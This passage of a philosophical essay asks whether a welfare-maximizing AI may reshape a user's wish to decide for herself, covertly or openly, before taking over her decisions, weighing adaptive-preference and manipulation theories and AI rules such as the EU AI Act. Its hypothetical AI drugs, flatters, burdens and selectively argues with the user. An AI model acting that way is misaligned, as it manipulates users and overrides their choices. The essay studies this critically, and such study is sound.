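Before industrialisation, people live in the society they rank highest of the three. Afterwards, people would hate to go back and are impatient for more, but they are less satisfied than their ancestors were, at 70 compared with 100. A utilitarian who uses only rankings cannot make a recommendation, because each group prefers its own society to the other's, while one who adds up amounts of satisfaction must conclude that industrialisation was a mistake.

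Elster finds that unacceptable. Part of the frustration came from people's release from adaptive preferences, and he thinks a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. He agrees with Friedrich Engels that the cosy existence of the pre-industrial poor "was nevertheless not worthy of human beings". He also says we do not want to solve social problems with vast doses of tranquillisers.

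He also points out a gap in his own argument. A study of American soldiers had found that they were more frustrated about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Better chances may have freed these soldiers from resignation, or may only have given them excessive hopes. A utilitarian could discount frustration that comes from irrational hopes. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because wanting something more makes people overestimate their chances of getting it, and the higher estimate then strengthens the want.

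An AI that takes over people's decisions moves them in the opposite direction, from frustrated independence towards contented dependence. If Elster is right, Ana's gain of 234 units over forty years does not settle whether the AI should do this. But he does not say how much satisfaction would make up for a given loss of autonomy, so we cannot conclude from his argument that 234 units is too little.

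### When preferences adapt without limit

The philosopher Richard Holton takes the difficulty further in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). If people's preferences adapted infinitely, whatever anyone did would satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy people's preferences would give no guidance.

Suppose that all of Ana's tastes, not only her wish to decide, adjusted fully and painlessly to whatever she got. She would score a perfect 60 a year whether she or the AI ran her life, even in a dull job and a damp flat. The gain from the AI's choices, g, would be zero. The AI would have no reason to prefer taking over or leaving her in charge, so the smallest difference in effort would decide whether it took over.

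So the case for reshaping Ana relies on some of her preferences adapting more easily than others. Her attachment to control has to be easy to change, but her tastes in work, money and health have to stay fixed, because they are the standard by which the AI chooses better than she does. If the AI could change any of her preferences, it would need a reason to judge success by some and treat others as obstacles. Total welfare doesn't provide that reason, because it would be just as high if the AI changed all of them.

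### What might be wrong with an adapted preference

Elster thinks that adaptation damages autonomy, but he ends up treating autonomy as whatever is left after excluding the bad ways of forming desires. Other philosophers have given different explanations of what is wrong with adaptation.

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry chiefly that contentment can hide deprivation. People who have lived with poverty or subordination all their lives often limit their desires to what seems possible, so their satisfaction makes their deprivation look smaller than it is. Sen and Nussbaum would rather look at people's *capabilities*, or what they are actually able to do and be. In their introduction, Sen and Williams extend the point to freedom, which may be valuable to people under a severely oppressive regime even if they lack the courage to desire it or the experience to think of it.

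In a 2011 book on women's empowerment, the philosopher Serene Khader is suspicious of a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and if she would probably give it up in better ones. Enoch uses a case of the kind Khader reports, in which a woman in South Asia goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. On Khader's account, a preference that merely fits narrow circumstances can be harmless.

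Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. A person decides for herself only if she would endorse her values on reflection and that reflection is independent. *Covert influence* destroys independence. It occurs when the explanation of a person's commitment is necessarily hidden from her, meaning that it would no longer explain the commitment if she knew it. Colburn's example is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience want ice cream in the interval and think they want it for its taste. Once they learn about the advertisements, they must either find their own reasons for wanting it or regard the desire as an intrusion.

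According to Colburn, the fox's new preference also has a covert explanation. The fox could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew that he believed it only because they are out of reach. Character planning is different because the planner knows what she is doing. An unconscious cause isn't enough to make an explanation covert. If it were, most desires for food or sleep would have covert explanations, since hardly anyone consciously cultivates them.

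*Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) turns the idea into a claim about welfare, that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go well only if the preference has no covert explanation. This would rule out some versions of the AI's plan. If the AI secretly replaced Ana's wish to decide with an equally strong wish for the AI to decide, satisfying the new wish would add nothing. If satisfying such a wish otherwise counts for 10 a year, her yearly total would be 48 instead of 58, below the 50 she started with. But like antifrustrationism, the rule doesn't protect her if the AI only weakens the old wish.

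Enoch separates whether adaptive preferences are rational from whether they are autonomous. It is usually rational to change a preference because of something about its object, such as news that composers earn very little. In adaptation, people change a preference because wanting the object is painful, but that pain doesn't show whether the object is worth wanting. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because one is paid to believe it. The AI's reason for reshaping Ana is of the same kind. She would be better off not minding who decides, but that isn't evidence that deciding for herself is worthless.

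Enoch doesn't think that this makes a preference less a person's own. Nor does he accept that a preference is autonomous whenever it agrees with the rest of what the person wants. The woman who goes hungry may endorse her preference, endorse that endorsement, and have no desire that conflicts with either. Enoch thinks this makes her less autonomous, because the oppression has been more successful. His point also applies to Zinke's method of changing a person's higher-order wishes first. The more thoroughly an AI used that method on Ana, the more easily she would pass any test of whether her wishes agree with each other. Enoch suggests that preferences lack autonomy when unjust conditions have shaped them in the appropriate way.

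Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, also uses a standard outside the person, but applies it to the options the person had rather than the one they prefer. This avoids telling people that what they want is worthless. It also means that two people with the same preference can differ in autonomy when only one had a decent alternative.

### In defence of wanting less

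Most people rely on adaptation, and some philosophers defend it. Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth acting on, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from the rest. Someone who learns to love the career she could get, and still approves of that love when she thinks about it, has no obvious reason to treat it as second-rate. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Bruckner replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Enoch also observes that causes people are unaware of shape many of their preferences, perhaps all of them, and that adapting can be an important way to survive oppression.

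This defence does more to justify Ana's choice than the AI's conduct. If she has got used to the AI and approves of the arrangement, it may be rational for her to carry on with it, but it doesn't follow that the AI was entitled to put her in that position. Similarly, people who lose a leg often do well to stop wanting the life they had planned, but that wouldn't justify someone in removing their leg.

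Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Suppose the hungry woman had instead acquired the same preference from a charismatic preacher, with plenty of food and other ways of life open to her. The preference would be just as bad for her health and no less unfair, which makes Dorsey's view attractive. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey that some adaptive preferences involve an error of their own, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. This account may well fit the fox, but it doesn't obviously fit someone who stops minding without giving herself any reasons.

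Stoics and Buddhists recommend wanting less as a way to live. Holton thinks their strategies can be perfectly rational, because they start from a wish to have desires that fit the world, while the fox in the fable merely undergoes a change. The chapter *Sour grapes* (2016), in the reissue of Elster's book, has as its epigraph a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that the fox's words would be good Buddhism if he had seen through the illusion of desire instead of acquiring an illusion about the grapes. Elster was less keen on complete contentment. He thought happiness needs wants that run somewhat ahead of one's means, and in the book's preface he saw some hubris in the idea of mastering one's own soul.

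If Ana took up Stoicism and trained herself not to care who decides, few of these philosophers would object, even though the result, including her welfare, could be exactly the same as if someone else had reshaped her preferences.

### Getting used to it, or changing first

The table applies the main diagnoses to Ana, assuming she stays healthy and prosperous throughout. In the first case, the AI overrides her and she gets used to it. In the second, it secretly changes what she values before taking over.

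| Where the fault lies | She gets used to it | The AI changes her first, in secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No freedom to do otherwise (Elster) | At fault: she had no alternative | Not at fault as adaptation, but Elster condemns it as manipulation |
| Hidden deprivation (Sen, Nussbaum) | At fault only if losing control is itself a deprivation | The same |
| Conflict with basic flourishing (Khader) | Probably not at fault, since her basic needs are met | The same |
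| Covert causes (Colburn) | At fault if the cause has to stay hidden from her | At fault if the change depends on secrecy |
| Unjust causes (Enoch) | At fault if overriding her was unjust | At fault if changing her was unjust |

Sen and Nussbaum look at what Ana is able to do, not how she came to feel about it, so the order of events makes no difference to them. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes planning one's own life and having control over one's surroundings, so she has grounds to object to both cases. The objection weakens if Ana can resume making her own decisions whenever she likes, because people may have a capability without using it. Khader developed her account for people whose preferences keep them hungry, uneducated or unsafe. Applying it to Ana would require counting control over one's own life as part of basic flourishing and saying how much control a person needs.

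Colburn's account applies less clearly to the first case than it seems to. Ana may know exactly what happened: she used to mind, there was nothing she could do, and now she doesn't. The fox has to deceive himself because he makes a claim about the grapes, but someone who merely stops caring makes no claim that the truth could undermine. Enoch's account does explain what is wrong when people resign themselves to being overridden, since overriding a competent adult is plausibly an injustice. But when the AI changes Ana before overriding her, the dispute is about whether changing her wrongs her, and the account can't be applied until that question is answered.

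Now suppose the AI works openly. It tells Ana that it wants her to care less about who decides, shows her the totals of 2,217 and 2,000, and explains every step. She can stop halfway, and for a year afterwards she can take back any decision. She lives comfortably before and after, so her contentment hides no deprivation. She knows why she has changed, so the cause isn't covert. She was free to go on deciding for herself, so necessity didn't shape her new attitude. If she agreed to it all, the injustice is also hard to find.

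By the values she has when the AI asks for her consent, the plan is worth 1,457 and being left alone is worth 2,000, so she ought to refuse. She will accept only if her attachment to control is weaker than these figures reflect, or if she cares more about being satisfied than about what satisfies her. An AI that needed consent would therefore reshape far fewer people than one that didn't. But an AI could announce its plan and go ahead over her protests, without any covert influence. Colburn claims that autonomy requires the absence of covert influence, but not that this absence is enough. This leaves room for some other complaint, but he doesn't say what it would be.

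Colburn also mentions someone who fails to plan his own character and puts himself in the hands of a master of covert persuasion. The technique is hidden from him, but he knows he decided to use it, and Colburn suggests that this decision is what matters. Ana might similarly ask the AI to make her stop minding being overridden. Anyone who still objects has to argue that control over her own life is good for her even when she doesn't want it, or that the AI influenced her wrongly even though it was open with her. Neither argument depends on her new preference being adaptive, which is roughly what Dorsey predicted.

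## Manipulation, and what makes a change of values legitimate

The AI could change Ana openly, leave her comfortable and keep her options in place, so the remaining complaint may be about how it influenced her. If some ways of changing people are wrong regardless of the results, an AI that always chooses the option with the highest total welfare will sometimes act wrongly. That would be a reason not to build an AI that fits premise 1, even if the other three premises are true.

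*Manipulation* is influence that people consider wrong because of how it works, regardless of its result. Philosophers usually contrast it with coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what makes it wrong.

### Four ways to weaken one attachment

Suppose the AI can lower Ana's attachment to control from 20 to 1 by any of four methods.

- A drug: the AI adds it to her vitamin tablets without telling her. Within weeks she hardly cares who decides, though her memory, tastes and intelligence stay the same.
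- Flattery: for years the AI praises her whenever she leaves a decision to it. It tells her that a mind like hers is wasted on insurance and tax, which exaggerates her gifts.
- A tiresome life: every decision she keeps comes with forms, phone queues and fourteen nearly identical options, while the decisions she hands over go smoothly. After some years she no longer wants to make any.
- True arguments: the AI gives her accurate evidence and sound arguments that running her own affairs matters less than she thought. She looks for objections, finds none that convince her, and changes her mind.

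Suppose each method yields the same 2,217 over forty years, compared with 2,000 if the AI leaves her alone. The AI then has no reason to prefer the arguments to the drug. Most people would see a great difference between them, and a theory of manipulation should explain it.

### Bypassing reason

On one common view, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives subliminal advertising and hypnosis as standard examples, though it adds that both are almost certainly much less effective than people imagine. The drug bypasses Ana's reason completely, because she starts to care less without first weighing or concluding anything.

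Taken strictly, the view applies to little else. Nagging, charm and guilt trips leave people able to deliberate, yet most of us would call them manipulative. Ana thinks about the AI's praise and about the forms and phone queues, and reasonably concludes that the forms and queues aren't worth her time.

A looser version counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation. This covers the flattery, but also a graphic warning about smoking and a smart jacket at a job interview, neither of which seems manipulative. We could treat some emotional appeals as rational, but then we would have to say which ones, which is nearly the question we started with.

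Other philosophers hold that manipulators work through a person's reason and damage it. According to Massimo Renzo, manipulators deliberately exploit people's ability to act for reasons, so that people respond badly to their reasons. His account fits the flattery, but it seems to leave out the drug, which makes no use of Ana's reasoning. Renzo could reply that drugging her is a different wrong, and perhaps a worse one.

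### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. On this view, deception is the kind of manipulation that tries to give someone a false belief.

In Noggle's 1996 account, whether an influence counts as trickery depends on the manipulator's own ideals, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. The flattery counts as trickery because the AI knows it is exaggerating. But suppose the AI believes that Ana's attachment to control is a burdensome quirk and that she would be better off with less of it. Then the drug corrects a fault in her by the AI's own ideals, so giving it to her isn't trickery. An AI that accepted all four premises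 would believe something close to this, because on those premises her attachment is only a drawback.

Jason Hanna and others use objective ideals instead. The drug is then a trick if and only if Ana is right to care about running her own life. To say whether the AI had manipulated her, we would first have to decide whether control is good for her regardless of whether she wants it. Premise 2 denies that it is.

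The tiresome life involves pressure more than trickery. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he should take a medicine but agrees to because refusing would upset his doctor. The doctor has made it awkward to refuse, without forcing or fooling the patient.

Noggle's *Mistake Account*, from 2025, is meant to cover both trickery and pressure. On this account, manipulators induce mistakes, which may be faulty beliefs, desires or emotions, or akratic choices, in which people act against their own better judgement. If Ana still thinks she should choose her own pension but gives in from exhaustion, her choice is akratic and the AI has manipulated her. If she decides that fourteen nearly identical pensions aren't worth a weekend, she is right, so on this account there is no mistake and no manipulation, even though the AI arranged those weekends to make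 her stop wanting to choose.

Claudia Mills would probably not call this manipulation, because she reserves the word for influence on what goes on inside a person, not changes to the person's circumstances. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules oblige her to admit him. The malingerer has tampered with the officer's beliefs but has only arranged the psychiatrist's situation. The AI also starts by changing Ana's situation, but it aims to change what she values. It better fits Anne Barnhill's description of some manipulators, who change a person's attitudes by changing her situation.

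### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, discuss advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers, software that nudges workers, and psychological profiling of voters. They hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily notice. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in people's decision-making.

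The view resembles Colburn's account of covert influence, and it is still common in research on AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user, and measures the effect by shifts in belief. That measure would detect Ana's inflated opinion of her gifts but miss the effect of a drug that changed what she wanted without changing her beliefs.

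The drug is clearly a hidden influence. There would be much less to object to if the AI listed it on the label and Ana took the tablets anyway. Making her life tiresome is also a hidden influence, as long as she blames the insurance company. The flattery is harder to classify, because she hears it and only its purpose is hidden from her. Radim Belohrad's version of the view covers this case, since he thinks manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones.

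But people often manipulate openly. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that because manipulation is sometimes overt, we need another way to tell it from other kinds of influence. If the AI told Ana that it would keep making her decisions tiresome until she stopped wanting to make them, few people would think its openness made its conduct acceptable.

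### Indifference to reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk looks at how the influencer chooses a method. A method *reveals reasons* to a person if it helps her to act, think or feel as she has reason to, because she recognises those reasons. Such a method can be emotional as well as intellectual. An influencer avoids manipulation only if the method reveals reasons and the influencer would have chosen a different one if it didn't. Klenk first called the manipulator's fault carelessness. But that word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care, so *Rethinking Manipulation* calls it indifference.

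One of Klenk's examples is a politician who finds that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, though she doesn't care about the environment herself. The voters have reasoned well, but on Klenk's account she has still manipulated them, because she used good arguments only for their effectiveness.

Ana's AI resembles this politician. It chooses methods by their effect on the welfare total, so it would have played a catchy tune if it had expected the tune to produce a total of 2,218. All four methods are then manipulation, including the true arguments.

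This account counts the hardest case as manipulation, but it also counts truthful advice from the same AI. An AI that satisfies premise 1 chooses every influence for its effect on welfare. It manipulates Ana even when it truthfully warns her about high fees on her savings, because it gives the warning to raise her total. To avoid this, it would have to care whether its methods revealed reasons, apart from their effect on the total, and premise 1 rules that out. Klenk can accept this because he thinks manipulation is often harmless, for instance between lovers, and that the context determines when it is wrong. But then calling the AI's conduct manipulation doesn't explain why reshaping Ana is worse than advising her.

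The accounts disagree about all four methods.

| Account | Drug | Flattery | Tiresome life | True arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trickery, by the AI's own ideals | No, if it thinks she should care less | Yes | No | No |
| Noggle's Mistake Account | If she was right to care | Yes | If she gives in against her better judgement | No |
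| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | Unclear: the praise is open but its purpose isn't | If she doesn't know who causes the trouble | No |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the AI uses them only because they work |

Shlomo Cohen thinks that influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, depending on features such as secrecy and the exploitation of weaknesses. He sees no sharp boundary, so he would not expect any one definition to fit. On his view, the drug and the flattery would probably be closer to the clear cases than the arguments are.

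### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation by an AI system could include, and the difficulties with each, but doesn't settle on a single definition either.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. If that reward were the welfare total, Ana's AI would gain 217 units by changing what she values, whichever method it used. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, because a system that behaved at random could manipulate someone by accident.

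A system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't imply that it has a mind or that its designers are less responsible. Carroll and colleagues describe one test under which a system intends an act if it performed the act, had alternatives, and expected none of them to turn out better. Ana's AI meets these conditions because it compares the totals before it acts. The test is hard to apply to a language model because we can't directly observe what it expects.

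*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If Ana knows about the influence, the AI is persuading her if she meaningfully assents and coercing her if she doesn't. The openly announced campaign of forms and phone queues would then be coercion, which may be the right word for making all her choices difficult until she gives them up. It is less clear how much she has to know, since she might know that an AI selects her options but not how its developers trained it. Asking people whether a system influenced them is also unreliable, partly because they tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

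*Harm* depends on how we measure welfare. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. All four methods leave Ana 217 units better off by the values she has at each time but 543 units worse off by her original values, so they harm her only on the second measure. We therefore can't use this definition to show that reshaping is harmful unless we have already rejected premise 4.

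Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it is harmful. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include software that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning. Such software is useful only because it changes what students believe, and a student can ask for that change.

### When manipulation helps the person

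Even if drugging Ana would be manipulation, it doesn't follow that the AI must never do it. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry imagines an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and this manipulation seems justified.

A less strict view is that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other reasons can outweigh it. On this view it is better to find a method that isn't manipulative, if there is one. Suppose the wrong of drugging Ana weighs as much as m units of welfare, and that honest arguments involve no wrong, succeed six times in ten, and do no harm when they fail. The drug is then worth 217 − m, and the arguments are worth 0.6 × 217, or about 130. An AI that ignores the wrong will use the drug, while one that gives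 it a weight above 87 will use the arguments.

The second AI has given up premise 1, because it counts m, which isn't part of anyone's welfare, but it still tries to reshape Ana. If it had no arguments to offer, it would drug her whenever m was below 217. If she had eighty years ahead of her instead of forty, the gain would be 497, so a wrong that counts once would have to be more than twice as large to protect her. Ruling out the drug however long she lives requires holding that the wrong is absolute, or that it grows with every year she spends with altered values.

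Harm to the person can't fully explain why manipulation is wrong. A *nudge* is a subtle, non-coercive influence intended to make people choose better, such as putting the salad at eye level in a canteen. Even if a nudge benefits people, it may still wrong them.

Many philosophers appeal to autonomy instead, but manipulation can sometimes support it. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend supports a choice she made for herself, though another way of helping her would have been better. The AI can't be defended this way, because it acts against Ana's standing wish and leaves her less inclined to run her own life.

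Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much about what makes manipulation wrong. She argues that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices, and that people who value their autonomy may accept some manipulation, as they do in courtship. This is a good point about ordinary life, but it is less convincing when the manipulator aims to remove a person's wish to choose at all.

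Renzo argues that manipulating people for their own good is wrong because the manipulator adopts the person's happiness as an end but doesn't treat her as a rational agent who is free to decide whether and how to pursue her own ends. That closely describes how the AI treats Ana. Sophie Gibert, by contrast, argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Drugging Ana infringes her right over her own body. It is harder to find a right that the flattery or the tiresome life infringes. She might have a right that others not change her values in those ways, but that is what we were trying to establish.

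### Which changes of value are legitimate

Another approach is to look at the change in Ana rather than the AI's conduct, and ask whether her new values deserve the authority her old ones had. Alignment researchers usually phrase this as the question of which changes are *legitimate*. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* treats that question as unsettled, along with the question of what welfare is for a person whose values change.

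A legitimate change can result from manipulation. If Ana gives up her attachment because she tested the AI's arguments and found them sound, she has good reason to keep her new view even if she later learns why the AI used them. Similarly, the voters who listened to the cynical politician have no reason to stop caring about rivers. Values can also change illegitimately without a manipulator, as when lifelong poverty lowers someone's hopes.

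Changes in values that come from drift, an act of will or a deeper transformation are harder to judge than those that come from learning. Someone may slowly lose interest in politics, practise an art form in order to appreciate it better, or come to care about different things after having a child. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that the later values in these cases need not be any better informed than the earlier ones. Adding up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves would require someone to choose the weights, and it would treat her as a series of moments rather than as one person leading a life.

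The same paper recommends that an AI act as a good assistant would, letting people's values grow through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection, volition and even drift, without manipulating or restricting those values. This advice is sensible, and on any natural reading it forbids the drug, but it doesn't specify which kinds of change are acceptable.

The researcher Nora Ammann calls this difficulty the *value change problem*. People's values are malleable, some changes to them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems are increasingly able to cause both. An AI that prevented all change would also fail people, because it would block the legitimate changes. Ammann's tentative criterion is self-determination, which roughly means that a change is more legitimate when the person is better able to examine, challenge and redirect it.

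The drug does very badly by this criterion, because by the time Ana could challenge the change, she no longer wants to. The true arguments do well, since she looked for objections before accepting them. The flattery distorts her opinion of her own abilities, and she would need an accurate one to examine the change properly. The tiresome life leaves her judgement intact but makes it tiring to use.

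Ana's case is still awkward even when the AI uses only true arguments. Her wish to run her own life is part of what would lead her to correct any change in her values. If she loses that wish, for good reasons or bad, she is less likely to resist the next change. Losing a taste for opera has no such effect, so it would be reasonable to demand stronger safeguards before an AI tries to weaken her wish to run her own life.

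The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a difficulty about asking Ana to decide in advance. Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it love their new lives, but nobody can know what it is like without becoming one, and becoming one changes what a person cares about. Paul thinks having a first child may be similar. In such cases, people can't choose rationally by imagining how good each outcome would be for them, though they may choose the experience to discover who they will become.

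If living without an attachment to control is like this, Ana knows less about what she is refusing than it seems. That weakens the case for treating her refusal as settling what is good for her. But it does little to justify what the AI does, because Paul is describing a choice that people make about their own futures, and an AI that secretly changes Ana's values makes that choice for her.

People also have wishes about how their preferences should change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these *preference-change preferences*, and distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. A smoker who wants to stop liking cigarettes has approved that change beforehand, while Ana has ruled hers out. These wishes could settle whether a change is legitimate in many ordinary cases. But as Zinke pointed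 out, an AI can change these wishes first, so Ana's wish protects her only if we use the one she had before the AI began to influence her.

A designer would also have to find out how a change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on training AI with people's moral judgements, argues that the right response depends on why the judgements changed. If people's later judgements reflect better-formed preferences, it suggests reweighting the data, and if their judgements merely fluctuate, it suggests a training method that tolerates noise. Suppose Ana makes 90% of her own decisions this year and 20% five years later. The flattery, the forms and the arguments could each produce those figures. An AI that simply gave more weight to recent years would treat the results of its own influence as evidence of what she wants.

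### Approval that the change produced

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people in advance how much they want to use it next month, and ask whether they approve of a change after it has happened. They offer this as a starting point, acknowledging that philosophers still debate whether we can compare a person's earlier and later selves in this way, and that a platform's interests may conflict with what its users want.

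Approval is evidence that a change was good only if people would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose half the changes that a system causes are good for people, and that people approve of 90% of the good changes and 30% of the bad ones. When someone approves, the chance that the change was good rises from 50% to 75%, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Now suppose the system also makes people approve of 99% of changes, whether good or bad. The chance then stays at 50%, so their approval is no evidence that a change was good.

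Ana is in much the same position. Reshaping removes most of the wish that would have made her object, and the AI also gains by removing any resentment about the reshaping. We would therefore expect her to approve whether or not the change was good. Her disapproval would be much better evidence that something had gone wrong, because she would be objecting despite the AI's efforts.

In 2019, the philosopher Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed a related problem for nudges. Supporters often justify nudges by saying they make people better off "as judged by themselves", but a person's judgement may depend on which way she was nudged. Suppose Ana would be glad to have given up control if the AI reshaped her values, and equally glad to have kept it if the AI left her alone. Her later judgement would endorse either choice, so the AI couldn't use it to decide between them.

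Approval is better evidence when the person could easily have withheld it. Ana could have rejected the AI's arguments, so her acceptance is some evidence that they are good. That evidence is weaker if the AI predicts her response to thousands of true arguments and shows her only the ones that will move her, because she never hears the true considerations on the other side.

### Rules that do not use a welfare total

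Some rules for AI systems restrict how the systems may influence people, whether or not the influence raises welfare. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that lists legitimate ways to change people's minds. Claude may share evidence, give sound arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. These rules clearly exclude the drug and the flattery, but they seem to allow the true arguments.

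The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. To pass this test with Ana, an AI would have to be willing to tell her that it chose its arguments to make her stop wanting to decide, and that it planned to take over once she stopped. The rule against manipulation isn't one of the constitution's hard constraints, which Claude must never break whatever the argument. It therefore works more like a very strong reason that could still be outweighed than like an absolute ban.

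The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and the concealment of relevant facts as steering. An AI that showed Ana only the arguments likely to change her values would probably break this rule, even if every argument was true. The AI would be pursuing its own agenda even if it cared only about her welfare, because Ana wants to go on deciding for herself and the plan to take over her decisions is the AI's.

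Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is narrower. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

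*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses an earlier draft of the Act, suggests using incentives, intent and covertness to identify purposefully manipulative techniques. A system would not have to plan as a human does, as long as we can understand it as planning how its behaviour affects some objective. The paper describes covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but cautions against relying on it in every case. On this reading, Ana's AI acts purposefully when it flatters her. A court could also find that the flattery impaired her judgement and led her to hand over decisions she would otherwise have kept.

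The harm condition is harder to meet. The Act's preamble singles out serious effects on physical and psychological health and on financial interests. Ana's savings have grown, her health is better, and she is content. A lawyer could argue that losing the wish to run one's own life is itself a psychological harm. To agree, the court would have to judge her situation by values she no longer holds, or decide that running her own life is good for her whether or not she wants to. If it measured harm by her present welfare, it would find that the AI had done her good, and the prohibition wouldn't apply.

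Legislators could write a rule that doesn't depend on harm. Carroll and colleagues report that financial regulators often describe market manipulation as behaviour that gives a false sense of supply and demand. American law requires intent for this, but British law doesn't. A similar rule for personal AI systems could prohibit giving people a false picture of themselves or their options, which would cover the flattery even if Ana did well afterwards. It wouldn't cover making her life tiresome if the AI was open about doing so, because Ana would then have no false beliefs about the forms, the queues or the reason for them.

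## Whether losing control matters to someone who no longer wants it

If a court treated Ana's lost wish as a harm regardless of what she wants now, it would be rejecting premise 2, which says that overriding a person is a loss to her only because she minds it. The best-known arguments for a loss that doesn't depend on how much she minds come from political philosophy, and they are about freedom rather than welfare.

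### Becoming free by wanting less

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) is the source of the objection that, if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a ruler could free people by removing the wants he won't satisfy. Berlin granted that these people would feel free, but thought the ruler would have created the opposite of political freedom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes negative liberty as a matter of how many doors are open to someone. On this account, what a person wants makes no difference to how free they are. If the AI picks Ana's job, pension and doctor, it closes the same doors whether her attachment to control is 20 or 1.

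This doesn't refute premise 2, because someone can agree that the reshaped Ana is less free and still deny that she is worse off. To conclude that she is worse off, we need the further claim that freedom is good for a person in itself. The tyrant example gives that claim some support, since most people feel that he has harmed his subjects. But tyrants usually rule for their own benefit and leave their subjects poor, and it is hard to ignore that when we judge the example. Ana, by contrast, is prospering, and her AI doesn't act for its own benefit.

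In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), the philosopher Philip Pettit attributes to Thomas Hobbes the view that a choice is free if the option a person prefers is open to her. On this view, a prisoner who wants to leave his cell is unfree, but he can free himself by adopting the warden's wish that he stay. Pettit agrees with Isaiah Berlin that this is absurd and that a choice is free only if every option is open, including those the person does not want.

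Pettit then applies the same reasoning to Berlin. Suppose the prisoner flatters the warden until he unlocks every door, though he can lock them again whenever he likes. Pettit thinks gaining freedom by pleasing a master is as absurd as gaining it by adapting to him, so freedom also requires that no doorkeeper has the power to close the doors. *Freedom*, a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls these the adaptation argument and the ingratiation argument.

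The ingratiation argument seems weaker to me than the adaptation argument, because flattery does change what the prisoner can do by letting him walk out, at least today.

 

In Ana's story, the AI has the power to override her from the beginning. Even before it changes anything, it leaves her alone only because 50 is more than 38.

### A kind master

According to Pettit, one person *dominates* another to the extent that he can interfere in her choices as he pleases, regardless of her interests or opinions, even if he never does.

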